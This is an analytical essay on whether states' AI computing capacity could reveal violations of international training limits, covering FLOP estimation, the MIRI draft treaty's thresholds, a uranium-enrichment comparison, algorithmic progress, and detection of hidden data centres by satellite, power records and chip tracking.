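# Whether prohibited or military AI work requires compute large enough to stand out

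## How computing capacity is measured and used as evidence

Training an AI model takes very long calculations on specialised chips. The chips are expensive, fill buildings and draw a lot of electricity, so outsiders can count them more easily than the code and data that go into a model. Proposals for international limits on AI rely on this. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the enforcement measures in eight such proposals, and most of the measures involve tracking chips, locating them or checking what they are doing. A narrower question is whether the size of a state's chip stock would reveal that it had broken an agreement it signed.

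The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists five reasons for focusing AI controls on processing power, or compute: the most capable AI requires it, large clusters of chips are detectable, governments can withhold chips, engineers can measure what the chips do, and very few companies make them (Taiwan's TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips). These reasons apply to the largest general-purpose models, which are the brief's subject. They may not apply to a targeting program or a laboratory's experiment with a new training method, which may also worry a rival.

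### Units and formulas

Computing work is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. A figure like 10^24 FLOP is a total, while speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The H100, a data-centre chip from the American designer Nvidia, has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s when it works with 16-bit numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls that speed one H100-equivalent and uses it as a unit so that inspectors can compare clusters of different chips. Under the draft, any connected set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) is a "covered chip cluster" and may operate only in a monitored facility.

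Number formats complicate the counting of operations. Many chips run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a developer could dispute how many operations a job took. The MIRI draft counts the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the raw number of operations.

A model consists mostly of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Training is any computation that sets or changes them. Most of it happens in pre-training, which uses a very large general dataset, and any later training is post-training. Fine-tuning is small-scale post-training that adapts a model to one task or one body of data. Running a model means producing outputs with it while its parameters stay fixed. The boundaries between these categories are not firm. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a research group that keeps a database of AI models, classes training as fine-tuning if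 the developers describe it that way, or if they clearly took a pre-trained model and trained it further in a separate phase. Scher and colleagues count any training of a model that existed before their agreement took effect as post-training, which has a lower limit.

There are two ways to estimate how much compute a job takes. One starts from the hardware:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds

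The third factor, utilisation, is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for other chips. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives a range of 20% to 60% for training language models. Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% for large runs spread over many chips.

The other way starts from the model. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and two rules of thumb cover most cases:

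training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

running FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

The factor of 2 comes from the forward pass, in which each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so the factor for training is 6. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) traces the training rule to a 2020 study of model scaling at OpenAI.

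Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, can be used to check the rule. The rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A detailed count, which includes the extra work that long passages of text require, gives 4.06 × 10^25, and Erben and colleagues regard the 6% gap as small. Meta used 16,384 H100s, so the hardware formula implies a run of about 68 days at 40% utilisation. Running the finished model takes far less compute. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 8 × 10^14 FLOP, less than a single H100 can do in one second at peak speed, and about 47 billion such answers would use as much compute as the training did.

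Fine-tuning can likewise require far less compute than pre-training. Adapting a model of 70 billion parameters to 100 million tokens of specialist text takes about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which 16 H100s at 40% utilisation would finish in under two hours.

The rules need adjusting for some models and training methods. In a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parameters for each token, only the active parameters count. Some fine-tuning methods freeze most of the parameters, which saves part of the backward pass but none of the forward pass. Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates attempts at problems and developers reward the good ones, takes more compute per token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to generate each token, a second by a reference model, and then the usual training compute, for a total of about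 10 operations per parameter per token.

An outsider who has counted a state's chips knows, at best, the first two factors in the hardware formula. Multiplying these by the time available and an assumed utilisation gives an upper limit on how much computation the state could have done. Erben and colleagues make the same point about records of the chips a cloud customer has rented. The utilisation range also makes it hard to judge how many chips a state needs, since the same declared work takes three times as many at 20% utilisation as at 60%.

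### The uranium comparison

Capacity-based inference means comparing a state's computing capacity with its declared needs to infer what the state is probably doing. Capacity beyond those needs is surplus capacity. Analysts of nuclear programmes reason the same way about uranium enrichment.

Natural uranium contains 0.7% U-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors use fuel with about 5%, and bomb designers prefer 93%. Centrifuges raise the concentration, and engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). The physicist John Holdren calculates in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* that a kilogram of reactor fuel takes 7.3 SWU and a kilogram of bomb material takes 202. By his figures, a large reactor uses about 20,000 kilograms of fuel a year, or 146,000 SWU. A simple gun-type bomb uses around 50 kilograms, or 10,000 SWU, and a more efficient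 implosion bomb about half that. Citizendium's *Separative Work Units (SWUs)* gives 120,000 SWU a year for a somewhat bigger power station burning less enriched fuel, so the order of magnitude seems reliable. A bomb therefore takes roughly 15 to 30 times less enrichment work than a year's fuel for a large reactor.

A state that enriches fuel for one reactor could therefore make the material for an implosion bomb with about 3% of its enrichment plant's annual output. Starting from its own reactor fuel would take less, because about 71% of the work is already done. Finishing 25 kilograms from there takes about 1,450 SWU, or 1% of the plant's annual output. Nobody comparing the plant's size with the reactor's needs would notice that. A state that downloads and fine-tunes a published AI model is in a similar position, since somebody else has already done most of the computing.

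Holdren estimates Iran's enrichment capacity before the American strikes of June 2025 at 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year, less than the 150,000 or so that its one power reactor, at Bushehr, needs. But Russia supplies Bushehr's fuel, so Iran had little current civilian use for any of its centrifuges, and even the lower estimate would have been enough for about six gun-type bombs a year or about twelve implosion-type bombs. Holdren concludes that Iran wanted a weapon option, insurance against a Russian cut-off, a start on fuelling future reactors, or most likely some combination. This excess capacity was evidence of Iran's purpose but did not settle it, and it stood out only because civilian demand was so low.

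Nuclear inspectors rely on measurements of material rather than on a plant's capacity. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how states declare the amount and location of their nuclear material, and how inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly check those declarations by measuring on site. These checks give inspectors a chance of catching a small diversion at a large plant. Computing leaves no comparable stock to measure, so inspectors could not verify last month's chip use unless someone had kept trustworthy logs.

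Surplus computing capacity is good evidence of prohibited work only when that work is large compared with the error in an outsider's estimate of permitted use. Suppose a state owns a million H100-equivalents and a rival can estimate its civilian needs to within 20% of that total. The rival could miss a violation that takes fewer than 200,000 chips. The variation in utilisation alone makes 20% look optimistic.

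### Weighing an observation

The likelihood ratio puts a number on how telling an observation is. It is how much more probable the observation is if a violation is under way than if none is:

likelihood ratio = P(observation, given a violation) ÷ P(observation, given no violation)

Multiplying the prior odds of a violation by this ratio gives the new odds. If the ratio is 1, the odds do not change, however striking the observation looks.

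In a hypothetical example, an analyst puts the chance that a state is cheating at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If the suspected violation needs a huge cluster, perhaps 90% of cheating states would show a visible surplus, compared with 30% of honest states, since honest states also buy ahead of demand or leave chips idle. Seeing a surplus then multiplies the odds of cheating by 3 (90% / 30%) and raises the probability to 25%. Seeing no surplus is stronger evidence in this case, because it divides the odds by 7 (70% / 10%) and lowers the probability to under 2%.

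If the violation needs only a few dozen chips, cheating and honest states show a surplus equally often. Both likelihood ratios are then 1, and the probability of a violation stays at 10% whether or not the analyst sees a surplus. The absence of a surplus would therefore not be evidence of compliance, though an official might easily mistake it for that.

### Facilities, workloads and rules

Detecting a facility requires different evidence from detecting a workload inside a known facility. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) accordingly divides the search for undeclared computing into two tasks: accounting for all use of the known data centres, and ruling out hidden ones. A building may attract attention through its cooling equipment or power draw, while a workload is detectable, if at all, from how the chips behave. Satellite images would not show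 that one customer has held tens of thousands of tightly connected chips for weeks, but a cloud company can see this, and Erben and colleagues would treat it as evidence of a large training run.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that hidden sites become harder to find as they shrink, but that size affects monitoring inside a known site less because inspectors can cover each chip individually. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers leaving out clusters too small for a large run, but warns that developers may learn to combine many small clusters over a network.

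Outsiders who use computing capacity as evidence of forbidden work compare the total capacity of a facility or country with its declared needs. A state can move forbidden work into a declared data centre without changing that total, because the work can displace another job instead of requiring new buildings or chips.

What counts as forbidden depends on the agreement. Under a draft like that of Scher and colleagues, activities fall into a grid of four:

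| | Large compute | Small compute |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Training a new general-purpose model above the agreed limit | Research into banned training methods |
| Permitted | Running existing models for a whole population, or for an intelligence service | Fine-tuning an existing model for a military staff; software that guides a drone |

Capacity evidence is most likely to help detect prohibited work that needs a lot of compute. Prohibited work that needs little compute can go ahead without any surplus capacity. Permitted work that needs a lot can produce a surplus in a state that has broken no rule, particularly if the state keeps the work secret and leaves it out of its declared needs.

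The grid has no row for military work, because "military" and "prohibited" are different categories. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examined set numerical ceilings on training, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, regardless of who is training the model or why. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty treats unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. It also lets the treaty's technical body approve larger runs for uses that body considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

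States could also agree to limit military uses of AI, and Baker and colleagues include such limits among the rules that verification might support. But counting chips would not show whether a military uses an AI system, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board lists checking for use in a particular sector, such as the military, separately from tracking compute capacity. A military that ran a published model on ten thousand declared and monitored chips would break none of the training limits in the MIRI draft, though neighbouring states might fear it more than a laboratory that broke those limits.

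## A training run above a draft treaty's limit

MIRI's November 2025 draft treaty is the most detailed public proposal for banning large training runs, and its limits are precise enough that we can calculate how many chips a violation would require. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it can be done safely. Because the training limits are set in numbers of operations, a developer can break them by training a harmless model, and might conceivably build a dangerous one without breaking them.

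### The limits and the reasons for them

Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. They expect models trained with less compute than that to be safe with 2025 algorithms, and they want some margin in case algorithms improve. Several near-frontier models of that year exceeded the limit, including DeepSeek-V3 from China (3 × 10^24) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). A companion post, MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, estimates that a run at the limit would cost around a million dollars.

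The draft treaty sets a lower limit, 10^23 FLOP, for post-training, mainly because of models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. According to the paper, there is no feasible way to stop people from using these models, but a treaty could prevent large modifications.

A training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs permission. The developer must hand over its code, data and an estimate of total compute beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing. The run may use only techniques on an approved list, and the treaty's technical body can pause it. Scher and colleagues chose 10^22 because hobbyists would not reach it by accident and because models trained with that much compute have so far appeared innocuous. Supervising runs above that threshold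 would also show the technical body whether algorithms were still improving despite the treaty's ban on research to improve them.

The hardware limit is 16 H100-equivalents, or the 1,280 gigabytes of memory that 16 H100s carry. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on a job. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would be over the limit. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares 16 H100s to a well-funded university laboratory's cluster. Few private individuals own that many, and a developer with only 16 would need a very long time to reach 10^24 FLOP. A lower limit would restrict cheating further, but small clusters are hard to find, and the *Summary* expects even the current limit to be challenging to enforce.

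The draft allows exemptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, though the United States and China can each veto any exemption. An exempt project could exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or could count on approval for anything smaller. Exemptions make a state's computing capacity weaker evidence of prohibited training, because a state with a large approved driving project has a legitimate reason to own chips that could also train a general-purpose model.

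### Chips, time, power and money

Scher and colleagues assume that a violator trains with 8-bit numbers and achieves 50% of peak speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. An H100 has a peak of about 1,979 trillion FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers, so each chip delivers roughly 10^15 FLOP/s. For 16 chips and the 10^24 limit:

10^24 FLOP ÷ (16 × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 2 years

The same sum gives the other run times:

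| Total compute | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (permission needed) | 7.3 days | 2.8 hours | 1.7 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP (post-training ban) | 73 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP (training ban) | 2 years | 12 days | 2.8 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 20 years | 117 days | 28 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | 200 years | 3.2 years | 12 days |

A less skilled developer who used 16-bit numbers at 40% of peak speed would take two and a half times as long. A 10^24 run would then need five years on 16 chips, or about a month on 1,000.

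The Anthropic and Amazon data centre at New Carlisle holds about 700,000 H100-equivalents, draws about 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. That is 1.6 kilowatts and $50,000 per H100-equivalent, including buildings and cooling. At those rates, 16 H100s draw about 25 kilowatts. A cluster of 1,000 draws 1.6 megawatts, about as much as 1,600 American homes, and costs $50 million, while a cluster of 100,000 draws 160 megawatts and costs $5 billion. For a single run, renting is much cheaper than building. If 10^24 FLOP costs $1 million, 10^26 costs about $100 million at the same price per operation.

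The cluster limit protects the training ban better than the post-training ban. Scher and colleagues point out that 16 undeclared chips would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which they consider somewhat impractical. But the same chips reach the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in 73 days. Somebody with half a million dollars' worth of hardware that the treaty would not require them to declare could therefore carry out a banned modification of a published model in under three months. Memory would be an obstacle with the biggest models, though smaller ones would fit. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the top downloadable models at around 1,000 gigabytes, which leaves little room on 16 H100s for the extra data that training requires. Most fine-tuning also uses far less compute than the post-training limit. The 70-billion-parameter example in the previous section took 4 × 10^19 FLOP,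 about 1/2,500 of that limit.

Even the two-year run may be more practical than it sounds. MIRI calls its length unprecedented and suggests that somebody might detect it. Epoch AI estimates that developers gain nothing from runs longer than about nine months, because they could start later with better chips and methods and finish with a better model. That reasoning assumes rapid progress, which the treaty is meant to slow. If it did slow the improvement of chips and algorithms, a violator would lose much less by starting at once and running for two years.

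### Large by which standard

The biggest current training runs are several hundred times larger than the draft would allow. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. The only figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos is a guess based on the company's chip supply. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt first put it at 10^27 and then at perhaps half that. Axios reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips in Texas and called it its largest run so far. If those chips were no faster than H100s and ran for three months on the assumptions above, the total would be about 8 × 10^26.

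The European Union's AI Act already uses a limit of 10^25 FLOP, which triggers extra duties rather than a ban. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above that line poses "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the authorities, test the model and report serious incidents. MIRI counts about 30 models above the line as of 2025, starting with GPT-4. Outsiders cannot always tell which models belong on such a list. When Epoch AI looked for models above 10^25 FLOP, several developers had published too little for a direct estimate, so it inferred the models' training compute from benchmark scores. Counting is harder at lower limits such as 10^23 FLOP, where Epoch AI warns that the true number of published models could be four times its projection.

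Whether a banned run is large depends on where negotiators set the limit. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared have limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Reaching the lowest limit takes 1,000 H100s running for 12 days, while reaching the highest takes 100,000 H100s running for almost four months. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). It could in principle reach the 10^24 limit in about 11 minutes.

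Whether a run stands out also depends on how many chips the state owns. In the earlier example, a state owned a million H100-equivalents and its rival could estimate civilian needs only to within 200,000 chips. A 10^24 FLOP run would occupy 0.1% of that stock for 12 days. A 10^26 FLOP run would occupy 10% for 12 days, or 1% if spread over four months. Both runs would fit within the error. To exceed the error for three months, a run would have to reach about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which is beyond any of the estimates for current models. If a state had only 20,000 chips, a four-month run of 10^26 FLOP would take half of them. But a 10^24 FLOP run over four months needs only 100 chips, too few to show up in an estimate of either state's needs.

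In its post on the thresholds, MIRI acknowledges that 100,000 chips and a 10^26 run are "much more noticeable" than 1,000 chips and a 10^24 run, and that this is a reason for higher limits. MIRI says it gave this point little weight, and that a cluster of 16 H100s probably cannot be monitored reliably. By contrast, the negotiators of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. Scher and colleagues cite this precedent when they discuss phasing in the declaration of clusters.

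The draft's limit is consistent with its aim. If a model trained with 10^25 FLOP might be catastrophic, a limit of 10^26 would be easy to verify but wouldn't prevent that model from being trained. Under the draft's limit, however, surplus capacity is very weak evidence of whether a state is obeying the training ban, so the draft has to rely on inspectors, chip registers and monitoring inside data centres. The next section considers whether outsiders could find an undeclared facility of the necessary size.

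### Better algorithms and a fixed limit

The compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls as developers find better algorithms and prepare better data. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress and express it as a yearly factor. At 3× a year, a model that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today would take 3 × 10^24 next year and 10^24 the year after.

Scher and colleagues use 3× a year, from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023. Most newer estimates are higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2× to 6×. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into a single capability scale and estimates about 6×, with a range from 1× (no progress) to 50×. Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is 10×, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. The highest estimate is MIRI's own. *Catch-Up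 Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16× to 60× for 2023 to 2025, depending on how one averages, and projects about 20× over the following year.

Small differences in the yearly factor become very large over three years. The table shows what each rate would do to the 10^24 limit if nobody changed it:

| Yearly fall | Fall over three years | FLOP then needed for what takes 10^24 today | Time for that on 16 H100s | Run today that a 10^24 run would then match |
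|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2× | 11× | 9 × 10^22 | 66 days | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3× | 27× | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| 6× | 216× | 4.6 × 10^21 | 3.4 days | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| 10× | 1,000× | 10^21 | 18 hours | 10^27 |
| 20× | 8,000× | 1.3 × 10^20 | 2.2 hours | 8 × 10^27 |

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, in three years a violator could use undeclared chips for a month to match a model trained with 10^24 FLOP today, although the run would still need permission. At a factor of 6, the run would take less than 10^22 FLOP and would not need permission. Above a factor of about 8, a developer who kept to the 10^24 FLOP limit could by then train a model as capable as one that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP today, roughly the scale of Grok 4.

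Scher and colleagues note that the size of cluster worth monitoring would also shrink by a factor of three each year. A limit equivalent to 16 H100s would fall to about 0.6 of one after three years. MIRI puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so inspectors would then be looking for clusters as small as a handful of home computers.

The reliability of these numbers is hard to judge. Researchers typically make such estimates by picking a capability level, listing the models that reached it, and measuring how quickly the lowest training compute among them fell. Few models have both a known compute figure and a comparable test score, so a single model can change the estimate a lot. Ho reports that the method occasionally produces absurd results, such as 30,000× a year, and accepts that the growth rates in his own earlier work might be up to nine times too high,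 as one criticism suggests. He still thinks "several times a year" is probably right, because different methods agree on that rough figure.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a more specific reason to doubt that a treaty would face the faster rates. It finds that much of the measured gain appears only in large runs. In its experiments, the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16, and the gap kept widening with scale. By Ho's account, the paper's figures imply that the compute needed for a given result falls by only 2.23× a year for runs of about 10^23 FLOP (the first row of the table). If that is right, a cap on the size of runs would itself slow algorithmic progress. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the result for 10^23 extrapolates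 across five orders of magnitude, and it leaves out gains from better data.

Those data gains may account for most of the recent fall. Developers now train small models partly on the output of larger ones, which is called distillation. Ho's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of an earlier language model and used about 3% of the compute. Under the MIRI draft, people could keep using models that existed before the agreement, so a violator would have plenty of strong models to distill. That would help a state secretly match a rival's existing model, but would probably help less with building something more capable than any existing model, which is what the draft is mainly meant to prevent. Estimates of how fast others catch up may therefore overstate the danger of a violator building such a model.

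The draft also bans research into better algorithms, so the table shows what happens if that ban fails or comes late. Some of the fall in required compute has already happened. MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect one or two years after publication. At rates between 3× and 10× a year, the first year alone would have cut the compute needed for a given capability to between a third and a tenth. The treaty's technical body could lower the limits in response, and its director could lower them immediately for thirty days. Each reduction would make the smallest banned run smaller and harder to see from outside.

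### Arguments about compute limits

MIRI's post on the thresholds lists the main objections to such limits and concedes a good deal. The most basic is that compute tracks capability only roughly, since a model with good data and algorithms can outperform one that took far more operations to train. MIRI replies that it would rather limit capabilities directly, but a developer learns what a model can do only after training it, which may be too late. Compute is known in advance, and inspectors can check it. The post adds that compute would be a better guide under the treaty than it is now, because the treaty would keep algorithms, and to some extent data, from improving. That depends on the treaty's research ban working, and the banned research may need very little compute.

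Nobody knows how much compute it takes to make a dangerous model, either. Researchers can predict how a model's error in guessing the next piece of text falls as compute grows, but they can't translate that error into a list of things the model can do, and the prediction assumes that algorithms and data stay fixed. MIRI says openly that its numbers are a bet that nobody could build superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP and the methods that existed before the agreement, or with 10^22 FLOP and whatever methods people developed illegally afterwards. It argues for low limits by analogy with a driver in fog, who should brake if he knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead. This will persuade readers who already believe in the danger, but those who think it small or distant will mostly see what the limit gives up, and MIRI accepts that a limit set too low would forgo a great deal of value.

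A limit on training also misses capability that developers add later. Most language models used to take about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*. That began to change around September 2024, when developers found ways to improve models' reasoning through much heavier post-training. The draft's separate limit on post-training is 10^23 FLOP, which is what a model pre-trained with 10^25 FLOP would get at the old ratio, so it restricts the newer methods. It does not restrict how long anyone may run a finished model on a problem, and longer runs also improve results. Barnett, a co-author of the draft, accepts that this might eventually require monitoring how people run models. He adds that if dangerous results took a lot of compute, the work might be possible only on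 large clusters that inspectors already watch.

The draft's definition of a training run leaves it unclear whether the compute total includes generating training text with an existing model. A developer that moved effort from training to preparing data could nominally stay under the limit. MIRI agrees that the definitions need more work.

Scher and colleagues also concede that their agreement would fail if someone found a way to build powerful AI with far fewer operations than current methods need. Theft or an earlier violation could defeat it too. Barnett estimates that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on only a few. A state that already had a dangerous model could therefore use it on hardware below the declaration limit, without another training run.

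## Whether outsiders would notice that run

A thousand H100s can finish a 10^24 FLOP run in 12 days, and 100,000 can finish it in under three hours. A government that wanted to break the limit could build a large secret site or a small one, or use part of a data centre it had already declared.

According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), a good verification method gives early and reliable warning. A run that takes hours or days will probably be over before anyone can arrange an inspection, so early warning has to come from noticing that someone is building the site or buying the chips.

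### A secret site with 100,000 chips

Koopmanschap and Barten allow 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, so a site of this size draws about 100 megawatts (or 160 at the New Carlisle rate used earlier). Commercial satellite photographs of such sites show a very large flat-roofed hall, a substation, rows of backup generators and clusters of cooling fans, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. A resolution of 50 centimetres per pixel is sharp enough to show these features. Images at that resolution cost from $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so one set covering all of China would cost about $145 million at the lowest price. A government could afford that, and the large powers have their own satellites.

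Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is roughly this big. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* put it at about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, plus some older ones, for a total of 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts. The previous estimate was 89,000 H100-equivalents. The difference of 8,000 is modest for a site of that size, but it equals eight clusters of 1,000 H100s each. Because Horinger is publicly known, it is evidence of how well outsiders can measure a large Chinese site, but it is little evidence of whether they would find a hidden one.

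Ordinary photographs do not show whether the equipment inside a data centre is running, but thermal images may help. SatVu (2025), a company that takes thermal images from space, released one of a data centre in Rockdale, Texas, at 3.5-metre resolution, and says it reveals activity in the cooling systems and substations. The site belongs to a bitcoin-mining company. Bitcoin mining also turns a great deal of electricity into heat, so an image like this can show that equipment is running without showing that it is being used for AI.

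Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they do not rule it out. A state could generate the power off the grid, which would defeat any check of electricity records, or put the site underground. Seismic and acoustic sensors can detect an underground site's compressors and fans, but they have to be placed nearby, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for starting a search. They acknowledge that there is little research on deliberate concealment, and their conclusion is an informed judgement that has not been tested in a trial.

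### From 10,000 chips down to 100

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, outsiders can find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them, but far fewer below that size. The main reason is that cooling towers and large water-cooled plants make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts, so smaller sites use the same equipment as their neighbours. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres, and a building that small with a row of cooling towers looks odd from above, because only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

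| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | If nobody hides the site | If a state hides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large arrays of towers or chillers | Satellites find it | Difficult to hide, but possible |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Towers or a large chiller plant | Satellites mostly find it | Outsiders could miss it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of hospitals and hotels | Hard to tell from other buildings | Harder still |
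| 100 | 0.1 MW | Air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | No distinctive sign | No distinctive sign |

The building statistics come from official surveys, but the 10-megawatt boundary rests mainly on one experiment. Joshua Clymer built a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. In his test, it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). Four is a small sample, and none was between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real boundary could lie anywhere in that gap. Koopmanschap and Barten say that a bigger effort, or an intelligence agency, might find smaller sites.

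The boundary may also be optimistic. A search program has to reject ordinary buildings as well as recognise data centres. In a country with ten million large buildings, a program that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would give inspectors 10,000 wrong addresses to check. Epoch AI looks for data centres using news reports, permits and satellite images. Even in the United States, where researchers can read the permits, it says in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that some sites will be too obscure to find, and that the many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing.

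Electricity records have a similar limit. AI chips draw a high, steady load day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use less at night. But Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, and it probably misses many Chinese ones. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady loads of that size. A site drawing 1 megawatt resembles a cold-storage warehouse, and one drawing 0.1 megawatts is among millions of mid-sized customers. Outsiders would also need the electricity company's help to see the records, and a cheating government could refuse it.

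Other kinds of surveillance do not help much with small sites. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but the pictures still show only the outside of the building, and a state can close its airspace. Intercepting communications reveals little because the heavy traffic between chips during training stays inside the building.

The remaining source of evidence is people. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists protection for whistleblowers among its verification measures, and Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to work well, partly because they have strong precedents. An informant can also explain what a building is for, which a photograph can't show. But small sites employ fewer people who could become informants. Outsiders would probably miss a secret site with 1,000 chips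 unless somebody who knew about it talked.

Splitting work over many small sites weakens all these ways of finding it.

### Counting chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. Chips are closer to the activity that an agreement is meant to control, and few companies make them. Inspectors could start immediately by visiting each declared data centre, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Later, servers around the world could check each chip's location by exchanging signals with it, since the delay in each reply limits how far away the chip can be. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

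New chips would be the easiest to track. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and one, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, and that governments could halt production if that tracking failed. Chips that companies sold before the agreement would be harder to track.

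Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to count 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them. About 1.1 million of the rest are in China, and 3.4 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is not very reassuring, since a million chips would fill ten sites of 100,000 or a thousand sites of 1,000.

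The figures are estimates, not a count of chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how it estimates the biggest buyers' holdings. Nvidia has said that its top four or five customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against the companies' reported spending. This is a sensible way to estimate the holdings of Microsoft or Meta, but it could not reveal that 1,000 chips were missing, and it would probably not reveal that 100,000 were.

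Outsiders may also know who bought a chip without knowing where it is. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has located the buildings that house only 15% of the chips, though it was looking only for large sites. According to reporting cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may be somewhere else, even though the sales records list a buyer for every processor.

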